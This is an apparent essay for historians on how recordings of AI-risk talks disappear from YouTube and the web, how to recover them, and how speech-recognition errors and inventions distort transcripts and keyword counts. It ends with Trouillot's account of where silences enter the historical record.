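A video on an organiser's channel may be gone by the time a historian looks for it. Its owner may have deleted it, hidden it or moved it to another site, and the chance of seeing it again depends on which. No one appears to have measured how many talks about AI risk have disappeared, but counts of lost webpages and other kinds of YouTube video give a rough idea of what to expect.

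### How quickly webpages disappear

Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears*, from May 2024, measured link rot, the gradual failure of web addresses. Pew sampled Common Crawl, an archive that periodically copies parts of the web, taking about 90,000 pages for each year from 2013 to 2023, and checked in October 2023 whether they still existed. A quarter of all the sampled pages were gone, including 38 per cent of those from 2013.

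Dividing 38 by ten would understate the yearly rate, because each year's losses come out of a smaller number of surviving pages. If 62 per cent remain after ten years, a constant yearly rate r has to satisfy

(1 − r)¹⁰ = 0.62

The tenth root of 0.62 is about 0.953, so r, the annual rate of loss, is about 4.7 per cent. At that rate, half of all pages disappear in about fourteen and a half years, and about 40 per cent of pages from 2007 would still exist in 2026.

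The real rate isn't constant, however. About a fifth of Pew's pages from 2021 had gone after two years, whereas a rate of 4.7 per cent a year would have removed 9 per cent. If the 2013 pages also lost a fifth in their first two years, they lost only about 3 per cent a year after that. The best time to save a talk is therefore soon after someone posts it.

Pew counted a page as gone only if opening it returned one of nine error codes. A page that still opens, but with an empty box where the video was, would count as surviving, so the study may understate how often recordings on webpages stop working.

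### How quickly YouTube loses videos

Some of the best counts of lost YouTube videos come from computer scientists, who train software on long lists of clips and notice when the clips stop working. One such list, Kinetics, contains ten-second clips of people doing things like washing their hair. In October 2020, Smaira, Carreira and colleagues reported in *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700-2020 Human Action Dataset* that 220,033 of the 246,245 training clips from the 2017 edition were still available, a loss of 11 per cent in almost three and a half years, or about 3.2 per cent a year.

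*MoViNets* (2021), a paper on video recognition, reported only 215,435 available clips from the same list, although its count was more than three weeks earlier. Few deleted videos come back, so most of the difference probably comes from failed downloads or videos blocked in some countries. *MoViNets* put the loss at about 4 per cent a year, so even careful counts of one list can differ by almost a percentage point.

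Researchers at KInIT, a research institute in Slovakia, checked every week for three years whether the videos they had labelled for a 2021 study were still available. *Does YouTube fight misinformation videos* reports that 6.3 per cent of the neutral videos had gone, compared with 21.1 per cent of those promoting misinformation.

Videos on official channels can be much less likely to disappear. *HAPACT* (2026), a paper that uses film scenes from the Movieclips channel, cites an earlier finding that the channel lost only 0.3 per cent of its videos in the first eight months of 2020.

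| What researchers followed | Period | Share gone | Yearly rate, if constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webpages from 2013 | 10 years | 38% | 4.7% |
| Kinetics training clips from 2017 | 3.4 years | 10.6% | 3.2% |
| Neutral videos in KInIT's set | 3 years | 6.3% | 2.1% |
| Videos promoting misinformation in KInIT's set | 3 years | 21.1% | 7.6% |
| Videos on the Movieclips channel | 8 months | 0.3% | 0.45% |

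A research institute's own channel is probably more like Movieclips than a collection of home videos, at least while the institute exists. Over ten years, it would lose about 4 per cent of its talks at the Movieclips rate and about 28 per cent at the Kinetics rate. The lower figure is optimistic, because it is based on eight months when the channel's owner neither closed nor lost interest.

*CineMME* (2026), a test of how well software understands films, checked its 975 YouTube sources in July 2026 and found 50 (5 per cent) unavailable. Without the videos' ages, this figure can't be converted to a yearly rate of loss. The check also requested only each video's details from YouTube, so it could have missed videos that still have details on file but don't play in some countries.

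AudioSet, which Google researchers released in 2017, is a list of about two million short clips. *Semantic Noise Reduction via Teacher-Guided Dual-Path Audio-Visual Representation Learning* (2026) reports that about 350,000 of them, or 17 to 18 per cent, could not be obtained. Roughly 50,000 of the downloaded clips had no sound or had damaged pictures. Anyone saving a talk should therefore play the copy to the end before relying on it.

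All of these lists include only videos that stayed online long enough for someone to add them, so they miss many of the earliest losses. Tizzani and Mejova (2026), in *Engagement Trends in Online Vaccine Content*, avoided most of this problem by collecting videos about vaccination within a day or so of posting. Between November 2024 and May 2025 they followed 7,213 videos, of which 243 became unavailable at some point, half of them within about two weeks. Most lists would have missed Schmidt's Stanford talk, which was online for about a day.

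Loss can also depend on what a video argues. In Tizzani and Mejova's sample, YouTube was more likely to remove videos against vaccination, while uploaders were more likely to withdraw videos in favour of it. Based on KInIT's figures, if a collection began with equal numbers of neutral and misinformation videos, misinformation would make up about 46 per cent of the videos still online after three years. But YouTube has rules about medical misinformation and no comparable rule against predictions about AI, so historians have no reason to expect the same pattern among talks on AI risk.

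### What "unavailable" can mean

A recording may still exist even if its link is dead, and some missing videos can be recovered just by emailing the right person.

| State of the video | What a visitor finds | What a historian can do |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | An error message | Look for copies on other sites and in archives |
| Private | An error message, sometimes with the reason | Ask the owner for access |
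| Unlisted | Nothing in search, but the direct link works | Find the link in an old list, post or email |
| Paywalled | A request to log in or pay | Log in or pay, and note the date |
| Moved | An error message at the old address | Search for the title, speaker and event |

Private videos made up 46 per cent of the missing neutral videos in KInIT's study, while YouTube reported only 2 per cent as removed by the user and gave no reason for another 30 per cent. Tizzani and Mejova found no explanation for 116 of their 243 missing videos except that the video was no longer available. Historians often can't tell from the error message whether the owner still has the file on YouTube.

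Some disappearances are temporary. Pew Research Center followed nearly five million Twitter posts in 2023 and found that about 6 per cent vanished and later came back, perhaps because an account had gone private and then public again. A historian who finds a talk missing should record the date and try again a few months later.

Failing to find a video through search is even weaker evidence of deletion. In tests of the search tool that YouTube provides for researchers' software, Rieder and Padilla (2025) found that the number of videos returned for a given period fell sharply 20 to 60 days after publication, although the videos were still on the site. *YouNiverse* (2020), which describes a large collection of YouTube data, notes that the deletion of older videos could bias its sample towards recent ones. Incomplete search results and deletion, like the hiding of older videos, could each make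 interest in AI risk look more recent than it was.

### Why a second copy on YouTube may not help much

Two copies of a talk are much safer than one if they face separate dangers, but copies on the same platform share many dangers. YouTube could change a rule that affects both, or a company could make a copyright claim against both. If they are on the same channel, YouTube could also remove both by closing the account.

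Suppose that any single copy has a 20 per cent chance of disappearing within ten years. If the dangers were entirely separate, the chance of losing both would be 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. Now suppose that there is a 15 per cent chance of something that removes both copies at once. Each copy then needs only about a 6 per cent chance of disappearing for a reason of its own to bring its total risk to 20 per cent. In general:

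chance of losing both = shared risk + (1 − shared risk) × (separate risk)²

Here the risk of losing both copies is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.06², or about 15 per cent. The second copy reduces the risk from 20 to 15 per cent, rather than halving it to 10.

The 15 per cent is invented, but the studies often found losses that shared a cause. YouTube had closed the whole account in 50 of Tizzani and Mejova's 243 cases. Pew found that 25 per cent of webpages were lost, and that 9 of those 25 percentage points came from entire sites that had stopped working. A second copy on an independent site, or on a disk in someone's office, avoids most of these dangers.

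The video dataset Kinetics shows the benefit of saving copies. Its official version is only a list of YouTube links, but other people had saved the clips. *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (2022) reports that two collections held outside YouTube were significantly more complete than the set of clips still available through the original links.

### The Singularity Summit recordings

The Summit recordings survived several changes of web address and a sale. The Singularity Institute's original domain was singinst.org, and Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the first saved copy of the site to 14 September 2000. The institute kept a collection of presentations there, posted its 2010 videos on Vimeo, and later put Summit talks on YouTube.

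On 6 December 2012 Singularity University (2012), a separate organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded, announced that it had bought the Summit. The deal also included the Singularity Institute's brand and another of its domains, singularity.org. The institute kept its staff and research but had to change its name. It became MIRI in early 2013, with a website at intelligence.org.

The discussion under *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* includes a staff page at singinst.org and email addresses at singularity.org and intelligence.org. Searching all three domains may help find a lost Summit page, but singularity.org pages from after the sale may belong to Singularity University rather than the institute.

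Most of the recordings seem to have survived. For the seven Summits from 2006 to 2012, MIRI's index lists 148 items, of which 140 (95 per cent) have an audio tag. Five of the other eight have a transcript. The other three have neither: Cordeiro's 2010 talk on energy, and two items from 2011, a debate between Tyler Cowen and Michael Vassar and a talk by the quiz champion Ken Jennings. These are counts of tags, so a historian would still have to open each file to check that the recording is there. Someone might still have a copy of Cordeiro's talk, since it was among the first videos the institute posted in 2010.

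The transcripts have survived less well than the audio. MIRI wrote in its *Index of Transcripts* (2013) that all transcripts of Summit talks were available through its link. But volunteers in the forum discussion reported finishing at least eleven transcripts for talks that have no transcript tag in MIRI's index. Four are from 2008, a year with no transcript tags at all, and six are from 2009, including those of Anders Sandberg's talk on copying the brain in software and the philosopher David Chalmers's talk on the Singularity. The volunteers may still have their files. If not, someone will have to transcribe the talks again from the audio.

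### An interview that followed its show to Spotify

A recording can also leave a site because its owner sells the right to show it. In March 2017 the comedian Joe Rogan interviewed the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, on his podcast. The full video was on YouTube until Rogan made a deal with Spotify.

According to *The Joe Rogan Experience* on Kris Yotam's wiki, Rogan announced his Spotify deal in May 2020, episodes were to reach Spotify in September, and he stopped posting full episodes on YouTube in December. Old episodes, including the one with MacAskill, also came down from other platforms. The MacAskill episode remained on Spotify, where people needed a free account to play it.

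The effective altruism website's page for the interview, *Will MacAskill on the Joe Rogan Experience podcast* (2017), still gives the title, the date and a warning about explicit language. Pew's method would count this page as surviving whether or not the interview played. Even without the recording, a historian can use the page to date the interview and look for it elsewhere.

Spotify's exclusive arrangement with Joe Rogan ended in February 2024, when a new deal allowed his show back on other platforms, according to Fortune's *Spotify signs reported $250M Joe Rogan deal* (2024). AppleInsider's *Joe Rogan show returns to Apple Podcasts* (2024) said the "entire archive" of more than 2,000 episodes had returned. Radio Ink gave a similar total but noted that 111 episodes were still missing because Rogan and Spotify had pulled them over controversial guests and racial slurs. Rogan promised that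 full episodes would return to YouTube within weeks.

Old links to the show may still be dead even though it has returned to YouTube. A video keeps its address if the owner made it private and later public, but it gets a new one if the owner deleted it and uploaded it again, and articles that linked to the old address then still have dead links. A historian who finds a dead link should therefore search for MacAskill's name and the episode before concluding that the interview is lost.

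Fans had filled some of the gap by posting Spotify-only episodes on YouTube without permission. The Independent's *YouTube takes down antivaxx Joe Rogan interview with Dr Robert Malone* describes one case in which YouTube removed an unofficial copy of an interview about vaccines while the original stayed on Spotify.

### When a platform closes or changes its rules

Early lectures are especially vulnerable to site closures because many weren't on YouTube. From 2006 to 2010 YouTube limited most users to videos of about ten minutes, so anyone with an hour-long talk had to cut it up or use another site, and Google Video was an obvious choice. In April 2011 Google gave users two weeks before their videos would stop playing, then dropped the deadline after complaints. In 2012 it moved the remaining videos to YouTube and made them private. A lecture could therefore still be on YouTube but viewable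 only from an account its uploader had forgotten.

Blip.tv, which hosted many independent web series, closed in August 2015. Users had to move their own videos, so a talk hosted there probably survived only if someone cared enough to move it.

In 2021, YouTube decided to make unlisted videos from before 2017 private unless their owners opted out, a change Data Horde had warned about. It was a security measure unrelated to the videos' content. The change would have been particularly damaging to recordings that organisers had shared only with people who attended an event. The Centre for Effective Altruism's unlisted talks show how many videos one such decision could affect.

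Facebook announced in February 2025 that it would keep new live videos for only 30 days and delete older ones in stages, giving owners 90 days' notice to download them. A student group that had streamed a visiting speaker's talk on Facebook without saving a copy could lose its only recording if nobody read the notice.

An organisation that has closed may have nobody left to read such notices. The University of Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had directed, in April 2024. A closed institute's YouTube channel can stay online indefinitely because it belongs to an account, but somebody still needs the password to answer a copyright claim or opt out of a new rule. The Future of Humanity Institute's researchers also spoke at many other places, and the hosts of those events may have their own recordings.

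### Alan Turing's scripts

Two broadcasts in which the mathematician Alan Turing discussed thinking machines survive as typescripts, but no recording of either is known. In the first, a talk on BBC radio on 15 May 1951 called "Can Digital Computers Think?", he considered the possibility that machines would come to think better than people, and remarked that this would be humbling even if people could still turn off the power. The second was a discussion broadcast the following January.

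The script and the broadcast date show that Turing had raised the danger in public by 1951, more than half a century before Omohundro's talk about machines that would resist being switched off. Without a recording, it is unclear whether his remark about turning off the power sounded like a joke or a serious warning. He may also have departed from the script, although BBC radio speakers at the time usually kept closely to theirs.

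A modern talk can easily leave less behind than Turing's, which he had to write out beforehand. Someone who speaks from a few slides may leave no text at all, so if the only video disappears before anyone transcribes it, even the argument can be lost.

### Recovering a missing recording

The first place to look for a missing page is the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved webpages. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) checked how many of Pew's dead pages the Wayback Machine held. Of every 100 pages from 2013, 38 were no longer on the live web and the archive had saved about 15 of those, leaving 23 lost. Across Pew's larger sample of 5.4 million addresses, which included links from news, government and Wikipedia pages, counting archived copies reduced the lost share from about a quarter to a tenth.

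Other samples in the same article make the archive's coverage look better than it is. The staff collected 88,000 links from 2013 *New York Times* pages saved in the Wayback Machine, which is more likely to hold pages linked from those it has already saved. They found that 40 per cent of the links were dead but only about 2 per cent were also missing from the archive. A study by Old Dominion University found that 65 per cent of 27.3 million addresses were dead, and the archive had all of them because the researchers had drawn their whole sample from it.

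An ordinary archived copy of a talk's web page may preserve the title and description but not the video. Archive Team, a volunteer group that rescues websites, runs a separate project for YouTube. For each video, it saves the page, video, audio, subtitles and comments and adds them to the Wayback Machine. The volunteers concentrate on videos that are likely to disappear, so a talk on a channel that seemed safe may not have been saved.

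Even archived videos can stop playing. Archive Team reports that many YouTube videos in the Wayback Machine became inaccessible because of a mistake at the Internet Archive, which has reportedly fixed it. In one case, a video that wouldn't load was still archived in full, and a user reached it through a different URL containing its YouTube video ID.

That code is the most useful thing to recover. A historian can often find it in an old blog post or a list such as Slattery's spreadsheet of effective altruism videos, and then search for it in the Wayback Machine and on the open web. If that fails, a saved copy of the original page may give the title, date and running time, which help to identify a copy of the recording under another name. The historian can also ask the speaker, the organiser and whoever filmed the talk, because the original file may still be on someone's hard drive.

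### Checking a copy from a stranger

When the only surviving copy of a recording comes from someone unconnected with the event, a historian has to consider whether it is genuine. Software can now imitate a speaker's voice and face well enough to fool most viewers, so a familiar voice and stage are weaker evidence of authenticity than they were in 2010.

The best evidence is a copy that someone saved at a known date. If the Wayback Machine saved the video in 2011, nobody made it with the voice-cloning software of the 2020s. Someone could still have cut parts of the talk, but faking a whole speech would have required an actor or a great deal of work. A video that a stranger uploaded in 2026 could be a voice clone, whatever date appears in the title.

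If an archive holds the original file, researchers can check whether a copy is identical by having a computer calculate a short code, called a hash, from each file. Matching hashes mean that the files are the same, but a mismatch is little evidence of editing, because YouTube recompresses uploaded videos and even an unedited copy will usually differ from the original.

Without an original, a historian can compare the copy with independent descriptions, preferably using details that a forger would be unlikely to know. A perfect match with a published transcript doesn't prove that a recording is real, because anyone can feed the transcript to a voice program. The viewer's complaint about the unseen graph in Hassabis's 2010 video is a better test, because it gives the exact moment when the camera should be on him. A copy that shows the graph at that moment isn't the official recording, though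 it may be the unofficial version with slides.

A strange-looking face doesn't prove that a clip is forged, since the clip may come from one of TED's authorised dubs. A historian can check whether TED has published the talk in the clip's language.

The hardest forgery to detect would be a single false sentence in a genuine talk, because the stage, the date and nearly all of the words would match other records. Before quoting a surprising remark, a historian should therefore check it separately against a second recording, an attendee's notes or the speaker's writing from the same months. If none of them contains the remark, the safest course is to quote it with a note on where the copy came from, or to ask the speaker.

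## How accurate the transcripts are

Historians often work from a recording's transcript because reading is faster than listening and text is searchable. Software now produces many of these transcripts. It makes few errors with everyday words and many more with names and technical terms, which are the words historians are most likely to search for.

### Two errors in thirteen words

The tidied YouTube transcript of the questions after Yudkowsky's TED talk contains a serious error. Asked why AIs would do anything that killed people, he answers that the danger follows from "almost any of the strange and scrutable things that they might end up wanting". "Scrutable" means understandable, but he almost certainly said "strange, inscrutable things". His argument depended on nobody knowing what AIs will want, and a few minutes earlier he had called them "giant, inscrutable matrices". Checking the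 audio or TED's own transcript would settle the question.

The usual measure of such mistakes is the word error rate. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, give the formula as

word error rate = (S + I + D) ÷ N

where S is the number of wrong words, I the number of added words, D the number of missing words and N the number of words the speaker said.

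If Yudkowsky said "almost any of the strange, inscrutable things that they might end up wanting", the transcript reverses his meaning by replacing "inscrutable" with "scrutable". It also adds the word "and", which makes two errors in 13 words, an error rate of about 15 per cent for this phrase. If he did say "and", there is one error in 14 words and the rate is 7 per cent, but the meaning is still reversed.

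The same text has several other probable slips.

| Transcript | Probable wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "takes takes state, actors, and international agreements" | "takes state actors and international agreements" | The comma splits "state actors", meaning governments, into two things |
| "covalently-bonded equivalence of biology" | "covalently bonded equivalents of biology" | A technical point becomes hard to follow |
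| "super intelligence" and "super intelligences" | "superintelligence" and "superintelligences" | A search for "superintelligence" finds neither |
| "the killer argument for that" | "the killer argument against that" | Read literally, Yudkowsky is offering an argument for violence by individuals |

In the last case Yudkowsky may have misspoken, since the rest of the sentence, that violence would not work, makes his meaning clear.

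The questions and answers contain about 750 words. If all the suspected errors are transcription errors, and each split "superintelligence" counts as one wrong word and one added word, there are nine errors, a rate of about 1.2 per cent. That rate is low, but the errors can still change the meaning, as when the transcript has Yudkowsky calling the goals of AI understandable. The true rate is probably higher, because someone reading without the audio notices only the errors that sound odd.

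The error rate also depends on what researchers accept as a correct transcript. Mei and colleagues give the example of a speaker who says, "H- he wanted to, they were um, ball, they were having a ball". If software writes "He wanted to, they were having a ball", it has dropped five of 13 words, an error rate of 38 per cent. If the researchers first remove the same stumbles from their own transcript, the rate is zero. Most of the services that Mei and colleagues tested in October 2023 removed ums automatically, and Whisper sometimes removed repeated words. So an automatic transcript is poor evidence of whether a speaker hesitated, even if nobody edited the recording.

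### How software chooses words

Older speech recognition programs had two parts. An acoustic model scored how well each possible word fitted the sound, and a language model scored how likely that word was to follow the words before it. The program multiplied the two scores and chose the word or phrase with the highest result.

Suppose a speaker says "Omohundro", and the name fits the sound ten times better than some string of ordinary words. If those words are a thousand times more common in the text the program was trained on, it will still rate them a hundred times more likely than the name. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports that most advanced systems now use a single model both to match sounds and to judge how likely the words are. Such a model is also trained on examples, though, and few of them contain any given rare name. Whisper generates text one piece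 at a time, based partly on what it has already written, so one mistake can lead to another.

Transcription errors can be very strange. In an apparently machine-made transcript of *Joscha Bach*, a Lex Fridman Podcast interview with the AI researcher, an architect in Bach's family builds "100 Wasser architecture". Bach was evidently talking about the Austrian artist Hundertwasser, whose name begins with the German word for "hundred". The transcript also has "Haskell was free" in East Germany, where Bach grew up. He probably said "healthcare", but Haskell is a programming language, so a researcher counting mentions of programming languages in interviews about AI could wrongly include this one.

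Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Verifier's Floor*, measured how much more often speech recognition programs miss rare words than common ones. They ran three programs, including a version of Whisper, on recordings of people reading 500 sentences aloud. One program missed 1.5 per cent of common words but 33 per cent of very rare ones (those that occur less than about once in three million words). The other two missed 30 and 32 per cent of the very rare words. On a second set of recordings, with more names and numbers, the first program missed two thirds of the very rare words.

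One of the three programs had no language model and still missed 30 per cent, so a bias towards common words can't be the whole explanation. The sound of a name often fits more than one spelling, such as Bessie or Bessy. Borodin and colleagues counted a different spelling as a miss, which makes the programs look less accurate than they would to a reader, who would usually recognise the name. But it is the right standard for a historian using keyword search, since a search for "Yudkowsky" will not find "Yudkowski".

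### AI terms and people's names

AI vocabulary seems especially difficult to transcribe. *GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected recent English speech from YouTube and similar sites, about ten hours in each of 12 fields, and compared the output of 15 systems with human transcripts. The table gives the separate error rates for technical terms and names in six of the fields.

| Field | Lowest error rate of any system | Whisper large-v3 |
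|---|---|---|
| AI | 22.5% | 28.5% |
| Biotechnology | 14.3% | 16.3% |
| Law | 12.8% | 15.6% |
| Medicine | 12.3% | 13.8% |
| Finance | 10.2% | 11.6% |
| Humanities | 5.1% | 6.1% |

The best result on AI was worse than the best result in any other field, and most systems had rates between 26 and 30 per cent on AI. Tu and colleagues don't explain why. AI terms are often new, and many are acronyms or product names, so they may have been rare in the systems' training data. The figures are from 2026 and cover current terms, so they don't show how well software would transcribe a 2007 talk about "Friendly AI". A program could get that phrase right, because it consists of two ordinary words, and still get the speaker's name wrong.

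A good overall score can hide errors in names. In the English recordings that *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) used to test dictation software, names made up only 183 of 10,776 words. The system that did worst with names got them wrong 9.7 percentage points more often than other words, but this added only about 0.2 points to its overall error rate. The difference was clear for only one system, and for none in quiet recordings. However, the test sentences used names like Maria and Notion, while a historian of AI safety needs transcripts that get rarer names right, such as Omohundro and Goertzel.

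*OSynth* (2026) found that names, numbers and technical terms accounted for about two thirds of the errors in an OpenAI system's transcripts of business meetings, which have more specialised vocabulary. The software transcribed some acronyms correctly only after the researchers gave it a list of the workplace's jargon. The list did little to reduce errors in numbers, so anyone quoting a forecast or a probability from an automatic transcript should check the figure against the recording.

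Historians can use the same method by giving the software the names and titles from a conference programme, which Whisper accepts as a prompt. The software may then write a listed name when the speaker said something that sounded similar, so the extra hits need checking too.

*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 speech recognition systems on 12 sets of recordings. The comparison is useful for choosing software, but a good average score does not guarantee an accurate transcript of a panel on AI risk with several speakers and one bad microphone.

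### Accents

Early speakers on AI risk included Bostrom, from Sweden, and Jaan Tallinn, from Estonia, who spoke at the 2011 Summit. If transcription software makes more errors with their speech, a keyword count will understate how often they used a term compared with American speakers.

In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether the gap in error rates between accents was narrowing. They ran 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, and compared standard American or southern British speech with the accent in each set that had the highest error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it narrowed significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. The gap for most accents would be smaller, because they chose the worst accent in each set. But the results are good evidence against assuming that newer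 software transcribes all speakers equally well.

Automatic transcripts can be inaccurate even when the speaker's first language is English. In Tu and colleagues' tests, Whisper large-v3 had an error rate of 8 per cent on Indian English and 27 per cent on Scottish English. The two groups discussed different topics in different rooms, so accent may not explain the whole difference.

The choice of software can matter as much as the speaker's accent. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) compared four commercial systems on speech from the US Pacific Northwest. Average error rates were 15 per cent for white speakers, 20 per cent for African American speakers, 21 per cent for speakers from the Yakama, a Native American people, and 23 per cent for Mexican American speakers. But Amazon's highest error rate for any group, 13 per cent, was lower than Apple's lowest,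 14 per cent.

### Sentences nobody said

A wrong word usually replaces something the speaker said, but some software also adds whole sentences. Koenecke and colleagues tested Whisper on 13,140 short segments of interviews, averaging ten seconds each. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the others were a control group. The researchers ran the recordings through Whisper in April and May 2023, looked for extra words that differed between the runs, and checked the results by hand.

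The researchers found invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4 per cent. In one, a speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, and Whisper added that "he killed a number of people". They judged 38 per cent of the transcripts with invented text to be harmful, because they contained violence, false facts about people, or phrases such as "Thank you for watching". Their method would have missed any invented text that Whisper produced identically both times, so the true rate was probably higher.

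Whisper invented text in 1.2 per cent of segments from speakers without aphasia. That would mean about four inventions in an hour-long talk cut into ten-second pieces, but the figure is not a reliable guide to transcripts made today. When the researchers reran the 187 segments in December 2023, after an update, Whisper still invented text in only 12. They also reran 250 segments chosen at random and found one new invention. Five other companies' services invented nothing on the 187 segments, although those were segments on which Whisper was already known to fail.

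Whisper invented text more often in recordings with longer stretches without speech. A stage talk has many of these, including applause, laughter, music and pauses. Several newer tests have run Whisper on clips with no speech at all. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Barański and colleagues in which Whisper large-v3 wrote something for 40.3 per cent of such clips. On a different collection of city noises, *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reported 99.97 per cent for Whisper and 13.5 per cent for a rival program.

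Most of this invented text is harmless. In the *Calm-Whisper* test, Whisper transcribed more than half of the clips as just "so", and only 8.5 per cent of the invented passages were longer than five words or parts of words. But Barański and colleagues found that the invented text often included markers for applause. A historian studying how an audience received a warning about AI therefore can't rely on the word "applause" in a Whisper transcript without checking the recording.

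Longer recordings give the software more chances to invent something. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) found an invented sentence in four of 16 transcripts of whole conversations. One transcript ended with a credit for subtitles. In another, a woman was talking about her mother's death, and Whisper added, in German, "My wife, whom I loved so much." The subtitle credit is easy to spot, but a hurried reader could take the sentence about a wife as real because it fits the context. In a talk about the dangers of AI, an invented sentence on the same subject would be even harder to notice.

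### Transcripts that people made or corrected

In February 2023 Yudkowsky gave a long interview to Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, and later answered listeners' questions in a second session. Forum users posted transcripts of both. Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at MIRI, then published corrected versions because the earlier ones had many important errors.

The volunteer who posted the transcript of the second session had already spent more than eight hours fixing the machine's mistakes. According to the discussion under *Transcript Yudkowsky on Bankless follow up Q and A*, Yudkowsky sometimes spoke fast, some of the concepts were new, the recording had gaps, and the volunteer was not a native English speaker. A commenter, evidently Bensinger, still called the result "extremely error-laden" and doubted that it was much use unless people read it very carefully. Another reader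 listed more than 20 corrections, said there were more, and couldn't confidently reconstruct the words missing where the sound skipped.

One of the gaps is a missing name. Yudkowsky was praising people whose work he considered unambiguously good, and the transcript has two question marks in place of the person "taking a microscope to these giant inscrutable matrices". A reader identified this as Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, but wasn't sure that the name had come through in the audio. Anyone using the transcript to list the researchers Yudkowsky mentioned would miss Olah. A historian could reasonably accept the identification, but should note that it comes from a reader's knowledge of the field.

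The earlier transcript of the main interview, *Full Transcript*, now has almost the same text as Bensinger's version, so somebody has probably corrected it. This makes it hard to find out which errors people saw in the first weeks, when the interview was attracting the most attention. A critic who misquoted Yudkowsky then may have copied the error from the transcript.

People also make changes that software wouldn't. The volunteer cut Bostrom's Summit talk to almost a third of its length, which would distort any count of words. Suppose a 6,000-word talk uses "existential risk" 12 times, and a shortened version has 2,000 words and uses it eight times. The number of uses falls by a third, but the rate doubles, from two to four per thousand words. A researcher could conclude from the number that the speaker talked about the subject less than he did, or from the rate that he talked about it more.

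Volunteers also affected which Summit talks were transcribed. In the comments under *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*, one volunteer picked four talks that seemed most interesting, on longevity, social progress, brain implants and how society identifies experts. Another wanted to begin with talks they hadn't seen. A third was still working through the 2009 talks in order in January 2012. The results of a keyword search of these transcripts would therefore depend partly on the volunteers' interests and spare time.

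### How errors spread

An error in one transcript can end up in many places. If someone copies the text into a blog post and a journalist quotes the post, a researcher who finds the same words in both may think that two sources agree. The error can also remain in these copies after someone corrects the original page.

Errors can also spread from one recognition program to another. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) notes that Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper were trained on transcripts that Whisper had produced. If Whisper and Distil-Whisper give the same odd sentence, their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the speaker said it. A program from a different family is a better check. In Borodin and colleagues' main test, 54 per cent of the words that the first program missed were correctly transcribed by at least one of the two others. Running Whisper twice can expose some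 invented text, as it did for Koenecke and colleagues, but text that appears both times may still be wrong.

Large research datasets make the problem harder to see because they mix transcripts with essays and papers that people wrote and checked. One example is the dataset of AI alignment research that Jan Kirchner and colleagues compiled in 2022. Before counting terms in such a dataset, a researcher needs to know which items are transcripts, whether a person or a program made each one, and when. If the items aren't labeled this way, sound-alike mistakes and stray phrases such as "thanks for watching" suggest machine transcription, although their absence doesn't prove that a person made the transcript.

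If spoken material makes up a growing share of the collection, a technical term can appear to decline because transcription software misses it more often than writers misspell it. It is safest to count written and spoken items separately.

### Correcting a keyword count

Researchers can correct a count if they know how often the software recognises the term. Suppose it gets "superintelligence" right 70 per cent of the time, and a search of the transcripts finds 35 uses. The estimated number of times people said it is

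35 ÷ 0.70 = 50

This assumes that all 35 hits are real. If listening shows that five of them are mistakes, like "Haskell" in the interview with Bach, the estimate falls to 30 ÷ 0.70, or about 43. In general:

estimated uses = (hits − false hits) ÷ share of real uses that the search finds

To measure the share of uses that a search finds, a researcher has to choose some recordings at random, listen to them in full and count every use of the term. Checking only the hits would reveal the false ones but not the uses that the software missed. If the listener hears 100 uses and the search finds 70, the true share is probably between 61 and 79 per cent, so 35 genuine hits would suggest between 44 and 57 uses. The range would be wider if most of the 100 uses came from a few speakers, because software that gets a word wrong once is likely to get it wrong again when the same person says it.

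Searching for likely misspellings as well raises the share of spoken uses found. For example, adding "super intelligence" to the search finds both uses of "superintelligence" in the questions after Yudkowsky's TED talk. The listening test should use the same list of spellings as the main search, or the correction will be too large.

Applying the same correction to every group the researcher compares works only if the software recognises the term equally well in each. Suppose people said "superintelligence" 50 times in a set of talks from 2008 and 50 times in a set of the same size from 2023. If the older recordings have poorer sound, and the search finds 60 per cent of the early uses but 90 per cent of the later ones, it returns 30 hits for 2008 and 45 for 2023, an apparent rise of 50 per cent. Dividing both figures by the same number leaves that false rise in place. Transcribing all the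 talks again with the same program would remove differences between old and new software, but not the difference in sound quality, so the researcher would still need a separate listening test for each period.

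## What the filters do to historical conclusions

Poor sound in old recordings can make a word seem to become more common over time even if speakers used it at a constant rate. Editing, selective posting and deletion can also create false trends. A historian who knows how a collection came about can often work out the direction of the error, and sometimes how large it could be.

### Where silences enter

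In *Silencing the Past* (1995), the Haitian historian Michel-Rolph Trouillot argued that "silences", or omissions of events, enter history at four moments. Each has a counterpart in the history of recorded talks.

| Trouillot's moment | Counterpart for recorded talks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Making sources | Inviting speakers, filming and editing | The camera stayed on Hassabis while he explained a graph |
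| Assembling archives | Posting, hiding, moving and deleting videos | The Centre for Effective Altruism unlisted about a thousand videos |
| Retrieving facts to tell a story | Searching titles and transcripts | A search for "superintelligence" misses "super intelligence" |
| Deciding afterwards what was significant | Choosing which talks to study | Present worries about AI draw historians to Omohundro's 2007 talk and away from the talks on ageing |

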